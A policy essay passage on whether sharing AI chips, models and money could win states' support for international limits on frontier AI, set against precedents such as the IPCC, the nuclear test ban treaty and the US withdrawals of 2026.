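A seat on a scientific panel does not guarantee that a government will trust it. In January 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change admitted that it had been wrong to say Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. India's environment minister then said his government could not rely on the panel alone, even though its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, was Indian.

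Ratification did not depend on balanced panels either. More than 180 states had joined the UN climate convention by the end of 2000, long before developing countries supplied half the authors. The convention required little of most of these states, so balanced panels could still affect whether states join a stricter treaty. Local experts may also help a government judge a proposal and carry it out.

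The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, offers poorer members concrete benefits. More than 300 stations around the world monitor for nuclear explosions, and states that have signed can use the data, which also help with earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings. The treaty's organisation trains specialists from these states and supplies some of the states with equipment.

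Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban treaty, most of them with no prospect of testing a bomb. But it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including China, India, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring data and training may have helped to bring in small states, but the holdouts with nuclear weapons have their own monitoring systems and much more to give up. Access to the data also gives states more reason to sign than to ratify, since they get it as soon as they sign.

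### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The 66 included the UN climate convention and the IPCC. IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations* also lists the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. The order covered the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine too, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

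The United States gave mainly political and financial reasons for the withdrawals. The White House said that many of the bodies promoted climate policies and "global governance" that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). The administration also called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" (Columbia Law School, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a review of further organisations was continuing (Dawn, *Trump pulls US out of dozens of international organisations*, 2026). The United States is separately due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of December 2026. It has objected to UNESCO's social and cultural programmes and its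 admission of Palestine.

Neither ITER nor the Antarctic Treaty was on the January list, possibly because the administration objected most to science that supports limits it opposes. If so, the withdrawals illustrate the drawback of linkage in Carraro and Marchiori's model, where some states give up shared research to avoid the limits tied to it. But the list also included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which mainly collects statistics, so a general dislike of paying for international bodies probably mattered too.

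As with WHO, the United States loses little knowledge by leaving the IPCC. American scientists can still write for the panel if another organisation nominates them, but the government gives up its say over the choice of authors and the wording of the summaries.

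## Sharing the benefits of AI to win support for AI agreements

Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. A country that lost access to the best of these chips would lose much more than the United States did by leaving the IPCC. Several researchers therefore propose that leading countries share chips, models or money with states that accept limits on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

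### What the proposals offer

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, mainly to help poorer members. O'Keefe intends this to compensate states for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and software.

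*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would use access to advanced chips as the reward. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), an Oxford proposal by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

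The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it offers | Mainly to whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Cheaper access to models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training, cash | Poorer members | Regulating frontier AI and helping to keep it from non-members |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | A joint laboratory, AI resources, trade in AI products | States behind the leaders | Audits of large AI projects, with power to pause them |
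| Scher and colleagues | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | States other than the United States and China | A halt to large-scale training and monitoring of chips |
| Adan and colleagues | Money, technology, skills | Developing countries | Safe use and no spread of dangerous capabilities |

Governments may favour benefit sharing for reasons unrelated to any treaty. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three motives: helping poorer countries to grow, giving them more control over technology they depend on, and serving the geopolitical aims of the leading states. A donor that mainly wants to reduce poverty has little reason to withhold help from a country that refuses a safety agreement, but a donor that wants other states to accept limits does. It can attach conditions to any of the three things Dennis and colleagues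 say countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns.

A strict limit on AI development also leaves fewer benefits to share. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Members could keep using existing AI and the chips to run it, and could develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but nobody would build stronger general models. O'Keefe's package, by contrast, would become more valuable as AI improved.

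### The United States and China

Restraint by the two leading states matters most, but offering them AI is unlikely to secure it. The United States already has what these proposals offer. Sharing AI with other countries could bring its companies customers and win support for its export controls, which depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These benefits are a reason to share AI, but they don't compensate the United States for slowing its own developers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, and they expect fear of extinction to persuade both governments.

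China has more to gain, because American export controls deny it many of the best chips. Access to those chips is the offer China would value most, but the United States has the most reason to refuse it because the chips would also help China catch up. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a United States with a dominant lead might share some benefits with rivals on restricted terms, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. But a larger lead would make that promise harder to believe, since a rival could do little if the United States broke it.

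Benefit sharing might do more to keep the leading AI states compliant than to persuade them to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that great powers without control over each other's chips would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more if these states keep gaining from trade with countries that lack advanced AI. A leading state with many customers and partners inside an agreement would therefore lose more by cheating.

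### States that could catch up

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier AI and might join the leaders. An offer to share AI's benefits could work better on such states because they are unlikely to win a race and trying is expensive.

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of winning a race worth 100, and would spend 6 on it. Racing is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average. If the leader offers 10 to a state that stays out, the state does better by accepting if it thinks the chance of receiving the 10 is above 40%. But if the leader instead offers technology that raises the state's chance of winning to 30%, the state could take the technology and race anyway, for an average gain of 30 − 6 = 24. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of AI competition in which this kind of sharing makes a race more intense.

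Money and finished products avoid this problem, but they may not satisfy a government that wants to control its own technology. A state that closed its AI programme in return for access would be vulnerable if the supplier later withdrew it. The joint laboratories in *International Agreements on AI Safety* partly address this worry because members would take part in the work. One proposal would allow only the joint laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ operations, and another sets the threshold at 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded both, so the laboratory would have a monopoly on the most capable new models.

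Membership of such a laboratory could be very attractive, as CERN's has been, but CERN's members did not have to close their own laboratories. A state that joined an AI laboratory under these terms could no longer build a frontier model alone, so its share of control over the joint model would probably matter at least as much as access to the results.

### States that mainly want access

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI soon, so they would give up little by joining an agreement. An offer of shared benefits could probably persuade many of them to join. Their membership would not restrain the most dangerous projects today, but it could make it harder for developers to move to countries with weaker rules or for smugglers to resell chips.

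Rivalry between suppliers makes it harder to attach conditions, because a government that can get computing power from one supplier without accepting limits has less reason to accept them from another. O'Keefe expects his package to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer demands, and argues that recipients should help design the benefits from the start. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes shared benefits among its principles, and the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to build AI skills and widen access in developing countries.

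The American sum was also small. Divided among 130 countries, it would come to about $770,000 each.

Some recipients have leverage of their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggest that it could use this to demand access to advanced systems and the means to develop them at home. They fear that benefit sharing on American or Chinese terms would deepen other countries' dependence. India also demanded technology in the ozone talks, but over AI it could threaten to restrict sales in its market, which would directly cost suppliers money.

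### What suppliers could withhold

Downloadable models are the hardest benefit to reserve for members. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and the developer can't recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that downloadable models are quickly catching up with closed ones. The best of them are Chinese, and China is about seven months behind the United States. A state that refused an American offer could therefore hope to run a similar model within months.

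A seven-month delay in getting new models might still matter a great deal to a government defending its banks or power grid against attackers who already have them. Avoiding that delay gives a government much less reason to join an agreement if it wants AI for translation or tax forms, which older models can handle.

An offer of any particular AI model loses value as training methods improve. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs $90 million of computing to train today would cost about $10 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A supplier would have to keep offering newer models to maintain its leverage.

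Most countries can also buy access to AI already. In January 2025, ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia, according to Dennis and colleagues. They warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. A treaty could make access cheaper for members, or supplier states could cut off non-members, but then their companies would lose customers.

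Advanced chips are easier to withhold. O'Keefe reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of them and that only the Dutch company ASML could produce the most advanced machines needed to make them. The United States and its allies accounted for more than 90% of the supply chain's value. China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, states outside an American-led agreement will have another supplier.

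A supplier can stop future deliveries of chips but can't easily take back those it has delivered. A state with chips but no data centre could soon build one. According to figures in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a very large one is 12 months. A supplier has more control if members rent computing power from a data centre abroad, because the supplier can switch the service off.

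Even a successful ban on chip sales would delay other states for only a limited time. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a state with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two years, provided it learned the improved methods. The leader would presumably have a better model by then, so the ban would preserve its lead but would not keep any particular dangerous ability out of other states' reach.

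Suppliers must also be willing to keep refusing sales, which was the weak point in the simulated offer to bring the United States back to Kyoto. For example, an American export rule due to take effect in May 2025 divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. A government that accepted limits on AI in exchange for chips would have to consider that a later American president might sell chips to its neighbours without conditions.

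Withholding chips can also cause resentment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls have failed to contain AI and have made countries less willing to take part in safety governance. The report is not a neutral source, because Chinese institutions wrote much of it and China is a main target of the controls. But developing countries made a similar complaint about export controls under the weapons conventions. A chip agreement that looked like a way to preserve American dominance could meet the same resistance.

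### Sharing AI without spreading the danger

Chips and powerful models are dual-use technology. A model that helps a laboratory design a medicine may also help someone design a weapon, and a person who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. If that happened, the chips and weights offered to attract members would have helped create a new competitor.

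A supplier could let members use a model without giving them a copy. The model stays on the supplier's computers, and users access it over the internet. The supplier can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and cut off users who break the rules. Hosted access also makes it easier to withhold the benefit from a state that leaves the agreement.

Scher and colleagues would apply a similar principle to chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips ran existing models and did not train prohibited ones. Chips might eventually enforce some of these limits themselves, but O'Keefe calls this speculative, and nobody knows how well such chips would resist a determined government.

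Hosted access poses serious risks for the recipient because the supplier may be able to read its requests, which could include military plans or medical records, and could cut off its access during an unrelated dispute. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem with fuel. The terms that best protect the supplier are therefore least likely to satisfy a government that wants independence.

Several kinds of help carry less risk. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which can be shared without handing over frontier models. They also suggest sharing AI that detects outbreaks or defends against cyberattacks, since this protects the supplier too. As with vaccines, a threat to withhold such tools would therefore not be credible. The United States already gives China space surveillance data to prevent satellite collisions, without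 requiring a wider agreement.

### What governments have done

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states among the signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those three may have joined later, since the declaration remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Agency, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026).

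OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The Paris Call commits its signatories to work on common methods for testing models, share warnings of serious incidents and maintain ways to shut models down. It sets no shared limit on risk, and it promises members no chips, money or access to models. It mainly offers to share knowledge about safety, including a public collection of test results and tools. Non-signatories could use that collection too, so the collection gives a reluctant state little reason to sign.

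The United Nations has also focused on shared knowledge and discussion. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all countries the same evidence, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States can take part without limiting their AI development. The panel might still change what governments want, as scientists may have done over ozone.

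On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. The pools could reduce dependence on any one supplier, and their managers could monitor how members used the chips.

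O'Keefe's plan needs the United States to lead a coalition with common rules, but the Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments at home. In September 2026, President Trump brought together leading AI executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His administration is therefore unlikely to offer other countries chips in return for binding commitments.

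No binding AI agreement has yet tested whether shared benefits would persuade a state to accept limits. The AI convention that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not offer chips or models in return for restraint. Participants at the summit in Barbados asked for both parts of a possible bargain, computing power for poorer countries and an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, but by Xinhua's account they did not make either request depend on the other.
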